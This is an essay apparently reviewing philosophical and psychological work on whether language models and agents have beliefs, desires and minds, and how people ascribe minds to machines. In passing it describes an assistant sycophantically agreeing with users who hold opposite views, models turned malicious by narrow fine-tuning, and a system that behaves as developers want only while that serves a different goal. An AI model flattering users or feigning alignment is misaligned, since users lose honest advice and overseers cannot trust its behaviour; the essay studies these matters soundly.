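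Coherence could be harder to interpret in a model that has been trained for it. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes a method for such training, which takes the average of five probabilities, each reported in a separate context, as the model's belief. An interpretivist can say that this training gives the model beliefs, or at least clearer ones. For anyone who treats coherence only as evidence of beliefs, a good score after the training means less, as an exam result does when the pupil has practised on the same questions.

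### What a language model wants

Goldstein and Lederman's definition covers desires as well as beliefs, and an observer has to work out both together. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) shows why this is difficult. Models often gave useful estimates of how likely they were to be right, but kept answering even when a wrong answer carried a heavy penalty and declining would have scored better. Perhaps they don't act on their reported confidence, or they do but care little about the penalty, or they answer out of something like habit, as Adams's overtrained rats pressed the lever.

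Smolin and Wilder supplied a threshold, costs or payoffs in twelve of their thirteen decisions, so those decisions mostly show how well a model follows instructions. In the other, the model must supply its own priorities. If it recommends screening whenever the risk is above 10%, it acts as if missing a case were nine times as bad as a needless test. Such a preference is more plausibly the model's own if it survives instructions to the contrary. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a second paper by Yamin and colleagues that reports something like this. In it, models tended to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting the user's.

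*Utility Engineering* (2025) makes a bolder claim, that language models develop value systems of their own. The method is to collect a model's choices between many outcomes and check whether they fit a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the model prefers outcomes with higher numbers. No such function exists if the model prefers a holiday to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano and a piano to a holiday. One can also check whether the model's preferences about gambles fit. If the holiday has a utility of 10 and the piano 4, an even chance of either should have a utility of 7. The paper reports that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable.

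A consistent ranking is not enough for desire, though. A kitchen scale ranks vegetables consistently by weight without wanting the heavier ones. A language model has also learned from text in which people say what they value, so it could produce a consistent ranking by predicting which outcome people would call better. *Utility Engineering* relies on stated preferences, and the betting experiments show that what a model states can differ from what it does. Better evidence would come from tasks where nobody mentions the ranking. For example, if a model ranks saving an old wood above saving drivers five minutes, it should tend to route a road around the wood even when the person asking for the plan doesn't mention trees.

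Researchers have also tested how hard models pursue goals that people assign to them. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's behaviour with what the model can do, whereas MacDermott and colleagues' measure compares it with chance. Suppose a model gets 99% of price lookups and 99% of multiplications right. An invoice with ten items needs ten of each, so the model should get about 82% of invoices entirely right. If it manages only 50%, it apparently isn't making full use of its abilities. By this kind of measure, most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed.

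The paper treats such a shortfall as unwillingness, but it could also come from a missing ability that only a long task reveals, such as keeping track of which items are done. A high score is also inconclusive, because it doesn't show that the system really has the assigned goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with a different goal might behave as its developers want because doing so is useful to it for the time being. The 2026 paper proposes using both behavioural tests, including ones with altered surroundings and ones with several goals, and probes of the model's internal states.

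### From answering a question to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that a much shorter argument can show that a system has beliefs and desires. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers that it is Paris. They then add that anything that reliably answers a variety of questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows things also believes them. They also hold that answering a question is an action, that actions come with intentions, and that intentions come with goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent".

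They think behaviour is enough to establish that ChatGPT has mental states, just as people know that their friends have beliefs without examining their brains. But they don't say that mental states consist in behaviour, and they are not functionalists, who define a mental state by the part it plays in producing behaviour and other mental states. They say only that each link is a reasonable inference, which strong contrary evidence could overturn.

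They have a good answer to the complaint that a language model is just a sophisticated autocomplete. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, but it doesn't follow that it is only that, or that it is worthless. They also object to treating mistakes as evidence that there is no mind, since children give absurd answers and plainly have minds. This objection doesn't apply to the sixteen questions, where low scores suggest that "belief" is not a useful description, because Smolin and Wilder measure whether answers fit together, not whether they are correct. A model that was quite wrong about kidney disease would still score well if one mistaken belief accounted for all its answers.

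The first step is the more doubtful one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's outputs can have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models can't plausibly have the right kind. If so, ChatGPT may print "Paris" without telling anyone anything. Both sides link language to intention, but they disagree about whether it is more certain that ChatGPT answers questions or that it has no intentions.

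Block's machine makes it risky to rely on the observation alone. It would also answer "Paris", along with many other questions about France, so by the same reasoning we would have to attribute knowledge, intentions and goals to it. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the list inside the machine is the kind of strong contrary evidence they allow for. But then what is inside ChatGPT matters too. They argue in one section of their book that studying a model's internal workings can't help us discover its mental states, but the list in Block's machine suggests that it could still help us rule them out.

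## Chat assistants and language agents: what would have the beliefs

Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs and goals, but it isn't obvious what they mean by "ChatGPT". Suppose a town council is about to vote on closing the high street to cars. A cyclist asks a chat assistant whether this is a good idea. It says yes, and defends the answer when she raises doubts. At the same moment, a furniture shop owner tells the same assistant about his customers' vans and asks the same question. It says the plan is a mistake, and defends that too. Both conversations run on the same model. Does the model believe that the council should close the street?

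If a chat assistant agrees with two users who hold opposite views, ascribing an opinion to it explains each conversation well, but the two opinions contradict each other. We would call a person who did this a flatterer and ask what he privately thought. Before we can ask that about the assistant, we have to decide what would have the opinion.

### The model, the hardware or the conversation

The model is the obvious candidate for having the beliefs, since developers train and name it, and it gives the same answer about the capital of France in nearly every conversation. Chalmers rejects it in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), for three reasons that Beckmann and Butlin list in *Where is the Mind?* (2026). First, a model is an abstract mathematical function, which does nothing until a machine runs it. Second, it stays the same throughout a conversation, while whatever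 the cyclist is talking to seems to learn things about her. Third, its behaviour varies so much between conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires describes it.

The computers running the model are at least physical things, but if they had the beliefs, the cyclist could be talking to three different believers in one conversation. A service may process her first message in New York, her second in Texas and her third in California. Each of those computers also handles many other people's conversations at the same time, so one of them might be talking to the shop owner too.

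Treating the instance as the believer avoids both problems, because an instance belongs to one conversation, whichever computers run it (Beckmann and Butlin call it a virtual instance). The two instances in the example would then have one opinion each, so neither contradicts itself. This view also fits the evidence from Smolin and Wilder that instances of one model start with similar beliefs and diverge as they reason.

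Some services switch models during a conversation, for example by passing a hard question to a model that reasons for longer. If the beliefs belong to the model instance, the user is then talking to a new believer without knowing it. Chalmers therefore prefers to attribute the beliefs to the conversation thread, a series of instances in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that a service could in principle alternate between two companies' models at every token. He hasn't tried this, but he expects the replies would still make sense, and he doubts that a thread so finely divided is one thing. Chalmers could answer that the thread is intact because every instance still receives the history, but it would be much harder to say that the thread had one psychology.

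### What carries over from one step to the next

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks nothing in a chat lasts long enough to be the user's conversation partner. The essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* reports his comparison with a clinic where patients see a different doctor each time. Each doctor can read a full transcript of the earlier appointments, but this doesn't make them the same doctor. Birch thinks the transcript also provides nearly all the continuity in a chat, so the feeling of talking to one lasting companion is an illusion.

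The essay replies that doctors differ in far more than their notes. The comparison would be fair only if each new doctor had exactly the same brain and history of experience as the last. The essay also borrows Chalmers's example of a shopping cart on a retailer's website. The cart is real and keeps its contents even though many computers take turns maintaining it. This shows that something can last without its own hardware, but not that such a thing can have beliefs.

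Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by describing what a language model stores while it runs. For each token, the model calculates and stores many pairs of short lists of numbers, called keys and values. The key indicates what kind of information is available at that token, and the value carries the information. At each later token, the model calculates another list, called the query, compares it with the stored keys, and adds in the values whose keys match best. Llama 3 70B stores eight of these pairs per token in each of its 80 layers, so at the 101st token it can draw on 8 × 80 × 100, or 64,000, links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers.

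Some of this information resembles a mental state. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "rabbit" as a rhyme before writing the line, these links carried the choice forward. If a service had switched models after the words "His hunger", the new model would have received those two words, but it couldn't have used the old keys and values, which work only with the old weights. It would have calculated its own and might have ended the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a switch of models replaces one possible mind with another, so they favour the instance over the thread. If the same model moves to another computer, it usually recalculates the keys and values from the transcript and gets almost the same ones, so it keeps the plan for "rabbit".

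That last point gives Birch a partial reply. If the weights and the transcript are enough to rebuild everything, the new computer reconstructs the earlier state rather than inheriting it. Philosophers have long asked whether this difference matters for people. Derek Parfit imagined a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy on Mars. He thought that what matters is whether memories, intentions and character carry over, whatever the cause. But we may not need to settle that question to attribute beliefs, because a state that guided one reply in the right way could be a belief even if the believer lasted only a minute.

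### Personas

The instance also has a weakness as a candidate, because its character can change halfway through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin therefore consider personas, which they define as stable sets of dispositions that people can recognise as characters with fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits. Developers aim for the persona of a helpful assistant. A malicious persona also appears when researchers train a model further on some narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, and the model then gives malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

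In 2026, Christina Lu and colleagues looked for personas inside three models. They had each model answer questions as 275 different characters, averaged its activations for each character, and found the directions along which the averages differed most. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation in one model, while it took eight and nineteen in the other two. The main direction had teachers and librarians at one end and ghosts and demons at the other.

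A probe's reading of what a model prefers can also depend on the persona. In work that Beckmann and Butlin describe, when a model acted as the usual assistant, one probe gave a high reading for creative writing and a low one for writing a phishing email. Under a malicious persona, the reading for the phishing email was high. Other researchers found that a truth direction also changed with the persona. A researcher who reads a belief from a network may therefore be reading what the current character treats as true. But when models played historical figures convincingly, their truth readings stayed largely the same, so a model that talks like Charles Darwin needn't have anything like Darwin's beliefs.

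Beckmann and Butlin also tested how a persona persists, using a conversation that gradually leads the model Qwen 3 32B to talk as if it were conscious. Chalmers calls this sort of character Aura. When they asked the model ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the stored keys and values for its earlier replies by about 15% along the assistant direction, without changing the transcript. Asked again, the model called itself a language model all ten times. On twelve other questions, its score on a scale from 0 (plain assistant) to 9 (Aura) fell from 5.5 to 2.1. This is a preliminary result from one model and one conversation, but it counts against Birch, because the model took on two different characters with the same transcript and weights.

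The instance-persona view is one of two ways to attribute beliefs to personas. It holds that a mind lasts only as long as one persona is active in one conversation, so a new mind begins when the persona Aura replaces the assistant. Oddly, the new mind would have full access to the old one's memories from the start. We usually think of Phineas Gage as one man whose character changed after an iron rod went through his skull in 1848, even though his friends said that he was "no longer Gage".

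On the model-persona view, the mind is whatever produces a given persona in a given model, and it is present in every conversation where that persona is active. Beckmann and Butlin support this with the example of a user who loses her account, coaxes Aura back in a new conversation, and would naturally say that she had recovered her old friend. But on this view the cyclist and the shop owner were talking to the same helpful assistant, which both supports and opposes closing the street. Beckmann and Butlin think this is no stranger than one person having different opinions at different times because of different experiences. The comparison isn't quite fair, because someone who changes her mind gives up the old opinion, whereas the assistant holds both at once and can't use either conversation to correct the other. The view also requires personas to have clear boundaries, and there is still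 little evidence that they do.

The instance works best for predicting the reply the cyclist will read next, because it combines the persona with everything she has said. The model is enough to predict what any user will be told about the capital of France. Perhaps the two kinds of belief belong to different things. "The AI believes that the plan is good" is too vague to be true or false until the speaker says which thing has the belief.

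### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers says that a system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if people can suitably interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it is raining. Quasi-desires work the same way, and a quasi-agent is a system that acts on its quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Interpretivists offer the same definition as a theory of what belief is, but Chalmers uses it only to give a new word its meaning and doesn't claim that threads really believe anything.

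Chalmers accepts that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". In a passage that Congdon quotes, Chalmers says that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the size of the flat, and that quasi-beliefs need not involve any mental states. Block's conversation machine would have many quasi-beliefs. This is not a problem, because we can call the machine interpretable without calling it intelligent.

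Congdon objects that this only delays the real question, and that the word isn't much use if one prompt can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs by telling it to play a villain. The second objection is weaker than it looks. If the quasi-beliefs belong to a conversation, we should expect what people type there to change them, and an observer who has seen the prompt can still predict the villain's next reply. The changes would be a serious problem only if an observer could find no reason for them.

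The first complaint is largely right. With Chalmers's terms, an engineer can predict that an assistant will use Linux commands because it quasi-believes that the user has a Linux computer, without arguing about whether the assistant has a mind. So people can deal with a system as an agent without ascribing real mental states to it. This doesn't settle whether the system must have real mental states to be an intentional agent. A quasi-agent has quasi-beliefs by definition, but interpretivists and representationalists disagree about whether quasi-beliefs are ever real beliefs.

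### Role play and the chat game

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan recommends more caution about attributing beliefs to chat assistants. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) points out that asking a bare language model a question is really asking how a piece of text is likely to continue, and that people use the same name for the model and for the chat system built around it. Shanahan and two colleagues later described chat as role play, in which a model can produce a huge range of characters. On this view, the model in the high-street example produced one character who liked the plan and one who didn't, which is no more a contradiction than two characters disagreeing in a novel. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Shanahan (2025) suggests that even what the assistant's "I" refers to may vary with the context.

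This explains the changes of opinion very well. But playing a role takes intentions, as when a novelist invents a quarrel, so a model that literally plays roles has mental states even if its characters don't. If "role play" is only a metaphor, it leaves open what mental states, if any, the model has. The persona research also suggests that training makes the assistant the character a model normally returns to, rather than just one among thousands.

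Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, attributes some mental states to language models, but very few desires. He adopts Dennett's approach because it gives them the best chance of counting as believers. To test it, he asked ChatGPT where Balzac got married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and where Sally should go if Balzac is her favourite author and she wants to see the town where he married. Every answer was consistent with the first. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted these answers without ascribing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv, though in another trial ChatGPT said the wedding was in Paris. By this standard, language models have millions of beliefs.

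Dennett's strategy is to ascribe the desires that a system ought to have, given its needs. People inform, warn and advise one another because they depend on cooperation. A language model has no needs, so Frankish sees no reason to think that it wants to tell anyone anything. But an action requires some desire, so he proposes that a language model wants only to play the "chat game", just as a chess computer needs only the desire to play chess. In the chat game, text arrives from an unknown source, and the player has to produce replies that are informative, true, relevant and clear by the standards of human conversation. Instructions can change the rules for a while, for example by requiring verse. On this view, when the assistant called the plan good in one game and a mistake in the other, it was making a suitable move each time, not advising anybody.

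Frankish's distinction is hard to maintain on his own approach. Developers reward models for helpful replies, so a desire to help people would predict much the same replies as a desire to play a game whose rules require helpfulness. He says that two interpretations that make the same predictions may be mere variants of each other. He therefore has to rely on the claim about needs. But a chess computer has no needs either, and Dennett still found it useful to say that it wants to win.

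He also has to explain why people aren't merely playing the chat game. He answers that what people say fits with much of what they do without words. A man who says he wants a coffee also walks to the café and buys one. This answer works well for programs that only chat, but less well for programs that can also do things like book a table.

### Names that nobody had used before

Both sides of another dispute, over whether language models have intentions, agree that words get their meaning from somebody's intentions. Those who deny that the models have intentions can compare them with libraries or photocopiers. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare even if the wind blew the page into the machine, because the copied words inherit their reference from an author. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), first defend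 this view against the objection that language models write new sentences. A simple program that swaps names at random might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably keeps the structure of the old one. A language model similarly turns intelligible training text into intelligible replies, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

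New names are harder to explain because there is no earlier reference to copy. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although no author in the training text had used it for him.

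A defender of the library view has to find the missing intention in some human being. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- The people who rated the model's replies in training. But a model without this training could probably do the task well enough too.
- The developers. But one team might build a model for chatting while another builds the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first could produce a name that refers.
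- The person who wrote the prompt. But a random process might by chance produce the same prompt, and the reply would seem just as meaningful.
- The reader. This is the most promising, but it lets in too much. If a species of frog croaked something like "rain" only on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the next day's weather from it, yet the frog wouldn't have used an English word.

If the model has beliefs, desires and intentions, it can introduce a new name as a novelist does, and there is no puzzle about how the name refers. Interpretivists can accept this solution if ascribing such states to the model explains its behaviour accurately, in many circumstances and without much calculation. Lederman and Mahowald don't claim that interpretivism is true. A defender of the library view might also say that the reply states facts in old words with inherited meanings, and that these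 facts are enough to fix whom the new name refers to.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who deny that models have the intentions that meaning requires, would presumably say that "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody. This is less absurd than it sounds, because something can be informative without having linguistic meaning, as footprints are. The example is not strong evidence for either side, because most people have firmer opinions about human speakers than about invented names or a model's intentions.

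### A town of language agents

Language agents often store their memories and plans in plain English. The best-known early example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues described in 2023. Each resident had a written description of a job, relationships and goals, and could perceive and act only through text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, explain how the program for a resident worked:

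1. It recorded everything the resident observed as sentences in a file, the memory stream.
2. It used a language model, GPT-3.5, to score how important each memory was and to pick out those relevant to the current situation.
3. It had the model draw general conclusions from them, for instance about what the resident valued, and added these to the file.
4. It had the model write a plan for the day, stored that too, and revised it when something unexpected happened.

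One resident's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent went around town inviting the others, asked what they would like to do at the party, and added their suggestions to the plan.

It is easier to say what would have the beliefs here than in a chat. The residents could share one model and still differ, because each had its own memory stream. If one resident's memory stream recorded that the party started at five and another's didn't, only the first resident was in a position to believe it. The beliefs would most naturally belong to the memory stream, program and model together, and that combination lasts as long as the program keeps using the memory stream. An engineer could replace the model and keep the memories, although the new model might draw quite different conclusions from them.

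Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that nearly every major theory of belief and desire implies that such an agent has both. They begin with dispositionalism, the view that beliefs and desires are tendencies to behave and think in certain ways. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to want something is to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The host of the party seems to qualify. She also does well by the interpretivist's standard, since little besides the goal of a party connects her conversations that day. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, likewise used a motive to explain the conduct of language agents when it investigated an incident in August 2026.

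For a representationalist, the sentences in the file are good candidates for inner states with content. They resemble Fodor's language of thought more closely than anything in the Othello network does, and they can be read without a probe. But storing a sentence isn't enough for belief, since a diary stores sentences and has no beliefs. Whether a sentence in the file counts as a belief depends on whether the program retrieves it and the model relies on it. An experimenter could easily test this by changing "five o'clock" to "seven o'clock" in the host's file and seeing when she tells her guests to come and when she starts to decorate the café. The file may also conflict with what the model learned in training. If a resident's file says that the chemist sells bread, the model may still send her to the baker, and it would then be wrong to read her beliefs straight from the file.

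Shanahan's reading also remains possible, since GPT-3.5 had learned from many stories and could have written the host's plans by continuing one about a woman who wants to give a party. Frankish could add that everything in Smallville is text, so the town is just a longer game. Both replies are less convincing for an agent that sends real invitations and pays a real caterer. Such an agent would behave the same way whether it had a desire or only continued a story about someone who had one, and after weeks of consistent effort an interpretivist would see no difference. A representationalist could still find one by checking whether a single lasting state drives all the steps or the model improvises a new reason each time.

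### Does belief require consciousness?

Many people will object that a system that experiences nothing can't believe anything, and a few philosophers hold a similar view. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, includes conscious experience among the dispositions that make up a belief. Someone who believes that her train leaves at nine will tend to hurry at ten to nine, to infer that she has no time for another coffee, and to feel surprised if the platform is empty.

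Even this view doesn't exclude language agents outright. Schwitzgebel designed it partly for in-between cases, where it isn't quite right to say either that a person has a belief or that she lacks it. An example might be a man who sincerely says that flying is safe but grips his seat throughout the flight. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini infer that an agent with the right behaviour and reasoning but no experience would be a borderline believer. The hedonic theory of desire is stricter. It defines wanting something as a disposition to feel pleasure when that thing seems to be the case, and this implies that a system that can't feel pleasure has no desires.

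Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories of belief and desire don't mention experience, for good reason. Someone might keep a promise purely out of duty, getting no pleasure from it, and still want to keep it. If aliens arrived and began trading with us, we could know that they had beliefs and desires without knowing whether they had the kind of brain that produces consciousness.

The example of the aliens shows that we can recognise beliefs without first settling whether the believer is conscious. It doesn't quite show that beliefs could exist without consciousness, since we may be assuming that the aliens are conscious. Another common argument doesn't quite show this either. A woman in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, so a belief need not be conscious at the time. But she can wake up and think about it, and someone who ties belief to consciousness can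 say that this ability is what matters.

Anyone who thinks belief requires experience still has to say what experience adds. If a language agent keeps track of what is true, revises its records when the evidence changes and acts on them sensibly, a belief without experience seems to explain its actions as well as a belief with experience would. Davidson doesn't mention feeling either when he describes the primary reason for an action as a belief and a pro attitude that cause it. Experience seems much more important to whether things can go well or badly for the agent, which is a separate question. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly holds that ordinary practice gives us some reason to ascribe knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, because we can understand these in undemanding terms, but that we should be more careful about ascribing consciousness.

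## Moving shapes, computers and chatbots: when people ascribe minds

An appeal to ordinary practice depends on what people actually do. The bystander ascribed a belief to the delivery robot, but perhaps he could have stepped out of its way, or told it to wait, without doing so. Psychologists have been collecting evidence about when people ascribe minds since the 1940s. People readily describe even simple moving shapes as having motives, but they also seem able to treat a machine politely while denying that it has a mind.

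### Two triangles and a disc

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes by moving cardboard shapes slightly between exposures. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. At one point the large triangle hits the small one several times, the disc moves into the rectangle, and the large triangle goes in after it.

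The researchers asked 34 undergraduate women only to write down what happened in the film. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described the actions of living things, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story, often about two men and a girl.

Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 women to interpret the movements as the actions of persons. Thirty-five of them called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 said that the disc went into the house for protection or out of fear. This shows that viewers largely agree on which motives to ascribe once they ascribe any, but not that they would have ascribed motives without being asked.

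Another 44 women saw the film backwards and answered some of the same questions, such as what kind of person the big triangle was. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied much more. One viewer saw a man struggling with Fate, another a prisoner escaping his executioner, and a third a couple arguing over their child. Nobody had planned a story for the reversed film, so viewers who expect a story can apparently find one even when none was intended, though different viewers then find different stories.

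Heider and Simmel also used words like "chases" in their own summary, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. The film contains a real pattern by Dennett's standard of compression. But the people who moved the cardboard put that pattern there, and the cardboard itself had no desires.

The viewers presumably knew this. One of them wrote of "lovers in the two-dimensional world" and apologised for not having caught the exact conversation. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) calls ascriptions like hers ironic, because the speaker doesn't mean them literally. When we say that a dog is anxious about a thunderstorm, we mean it literally and would stand by it if asked. The film shows how easily people use mental terms, but not how often they believe what they say. The viewers also had nothing to do except describe the shapes, so the film can't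 show whether people have to ascribe a mind to something before they treat it as an agent.

### Polite to a computer

In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford started from the idea that people judge a teacher more kindly when the teacher asks for their opinion than when somebody else does. In an experiment published in 1994, they put a computer in the teacher's place. It presented each student with 20 facts about American culture, set a 12-question test, reported that the student had got eight right, and displayed praise for its own teaching. The student then rated the lesson and the marking on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful" and "fair". Some students did this on the same computer, some on an identical computer in another room, and some on paper.

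Each group had ten students. On an index of favourability, the computer scored 5.6 when students answered on the same machine and 4.5 when they answered on the other one. Politeness to the programmer does not easily explain this difference, because the programmer was the same person in both cases.

Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed this and related experiments. People also returned favours to computers, responded to computers' "personalities", and thought that a television set labelled as a specialist provided better content than one labelled as a generalist. Nass and Moon argued that anthropomorphism couldn't explain these results, and that people apply well-practised social rules without thinking about whether the rules fit. Participants firmly denied doing this. Monti and colleagues (2026), discussing the companion chatbot Replika, also conclude from this research that people can apply social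 rules to a machine without consciously believing that it is like a human being.

Sparing someone's feelings is a much richer way of treating them as an agent than expecting them to move. If people do this for a computer that they think has no feelings, then they don't need to believe that something has a mind before they treat it as an agent.

But perhaps the students did believe the computer had a mind, without noticing. People may deny on reflection a belief that guided them a moment earlier, and Nass and his collaborators sometimes described the effect this way. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) quotes a book in which Byron Reeves and Nass write that "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic". If so, the students did ascribe something like feelings to the computer, and the experiment is not a counterexample.

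As with the rat at the lever, a habit and a belief can produce the same behaviour here, and a similar remedy might work. Just before students give their ratings, the experimenter could tell them that the computer will delete the ratings unread. Students who were sparing the computer's feelings would no longer have any reason to be kind, but those acting out of habit would probably give the same ratings as before.

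Other experiments make it less likely that people unconsciously take computers for persons. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) had people chat by text with a computer that gave scripted replies. Participants who were told they were talking to a program behaved differently from those who were told they were talking to a person in the next room. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people made more effort to engage or appease an interviewer if they thought it was human. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* describes a brain-imaging study in which people interacted with a human, a robot and a computer program. Only the human partner activated the areas involved in tracking other people's mental states.

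None of this rules out that people sometimes ascribe minds to computers, or do so weakly. They may ascribe some mind to a computer, but less than to a person, and the people in the scanner weren't rating a tutor.

### The politeness that disappeared

A more basic problem is that the politeness may not last. Heyselaar repeated the 1994 experiment from its original scripts, leaving out the paper questionnaire. Her 132 participants rated the computer 5.7 on average, whether they answered on that computer or on another one. She had chosen the sample size to detect an effect much smaller than the original, so chance is unlikely to explain the lack of a difference.

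Heyselaar thinks that people respond socially to a technology while it is new. In the early 1990s even daily computer users mostly wrote documents and e-mails, so a machine that commented on their answers would have been new to them. She infers that people may also stop treating chatbots and robots socially within a generation. One kind of behaviour and one kind of machine are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. She also notes that people now sometimes assume, without realising it, that all computers are connected, so her participants may have been polite in both rooms. The figures would fit this, since 5.7 is close to the score the polite students gave in 1994, though comparing scores across nearly thirty years and two countries is risky.

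If her participants weren't polite at all, the replication can't show whether politeness requires ascribing a mind. But given that result, the case against necessity shouldn't rest on a study of 20 students using a desktop computer.

A third possibility, besides a borrowed habit and an unnoticed belief, is that people learn social rules meant for machines. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a revision of Nass's theory on which people who use machines a lot gradually learn such rules. Someone who tells a smart speaker "timer, ten minutes" would be following one. She expects it to respond, but she doesn't speak to it as she would to a person. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the word "sociomorphing" for perceiving non-human social capacities. They cite research holding that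 people respond socially even to things they don't see as humanlike.

*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that Nass's effect will persist with chatbots, which are still new and give much stronger social cues than a desktop computer. However, if people made no distinction between a chatbot and a person, rudeness towards one might spread to the other, and *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (2025) says it is unclear whether this happens.

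### Why people ascribe minds too readily

Freire and colleagues review an evolutionary explanation by the psychologist Justin Barrett. An animal that mistakes a wind-blown bush for a predator loses very little, but one that mistakes a predator for a bush may die. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running away does the animal 1 unit of harm and staying near a predator does 1,000. Running is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above one in a thousand, even though an animal that runs at about that level of risk will be wrong 999 times in a thousand.

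If people inherited something like this, their first impression that something is an agent is very weak evidence that it is one. The argument is plausible, but it concerns quick reactions to possible danger, and a chat window doesn't look dangerous. Language probably matters more with chatbots. Until recently, almost everything that produced fluent, relevant sentences was a person, so readers have had little practice at reading such sentences without assuming a mind behind them. Freire and colleagues call the resulting impression of a mind "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds.

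Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, propose that people also anthropomorphise because they want to master their surroundings, which includes being able to predict them. This sounds like Dennett's reason for adopting the intentional stance, but wanting to predict something doesn't mean that ascribing a mind to it will produce good predictions. If Waytz and colleagues are right, people should be especially ready to ascribe a mind to a printer that behaves unpredictably, even though believing that it hates them doesn't help them predict when the paper will jam.

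The mental states people ascribe also vary with culture. In a study that Freire and colleagues describe, people judged how plausible descriptions of human-robot encounters were. East Asian participants who believed more strongly in spirits in nature and objects ascribed more thinking to the robots, but not more emotion. Western participants who held such beliefs more strongly ascribed more emotion, but not more thinking.

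### Thinking without feeling

The difference between ascribing thought and ascribing feeling also appears in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), the best-known survey of the subject. According to Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception*, 2,399 people online each compared pairs of characters on one of 18 mental capacities. The 13 characters included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God, a sociable robot and the respondent (Harvard Gazette, *What does it mean to have a mind?*, 2007).

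The answers varied along two dimensions, which Gray and colleagues called "experience" and "agency". Experience covers hunger, fear, pain, rage, desire, pride, embarrassment, joy, self-awareness and personality. Agency covers self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought.

The survey's result supports the view that people separate thinking and planning from feeling, so someone can regard a robot as able to plan without supposing that it can feel pain. It doesn't show that people can see something as an agent without seeing it as having a mind, because the survey's "agency" is itself a group of mental capacities.

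The survey's agency also differs from intentional agency, which requires desires, whereas the survey places desire under experience. This is perhaps because people take "desire" to mean a feeling, like longing, when philosophers mean only a state that moves someone towards a goal. And because respondents compared characters, they could rank the robot above the dead woman for planning while thinking that neither plans anything.

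### Pictures of a robot

Marchesi and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, tried to measure directly whether people explain what a robot does in terms of mental states. Each of their 34 items showed three photographs of the humanoid robot iCub doing something, above a slider with a mechanical description at one end and a mental one at the other. To invent an example, the robot might be looking at a ball because its camera has detected an object, or because it is curious about the ball. 106 people answered online.

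The items were fairly consistent with one another (0.83 on a measure where 1 is the maximum), and people's scores weren't related to their education. The test therefore seems to measure something stable, but it is less certain that it measures whether people ascribe a mind to the robot. People may pick the mental description because it is more natural English. They also don't have to do anything with the robot or predict its next move.

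The slider also assumes that the more mechanically people see a robot, the less they see it as having a mind. *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, which presents a later version, acknowledges that this is only an assumption. An engineer can accept both the mechanical and the mental description at once, as Dennett's chess player could if she also knew the program.

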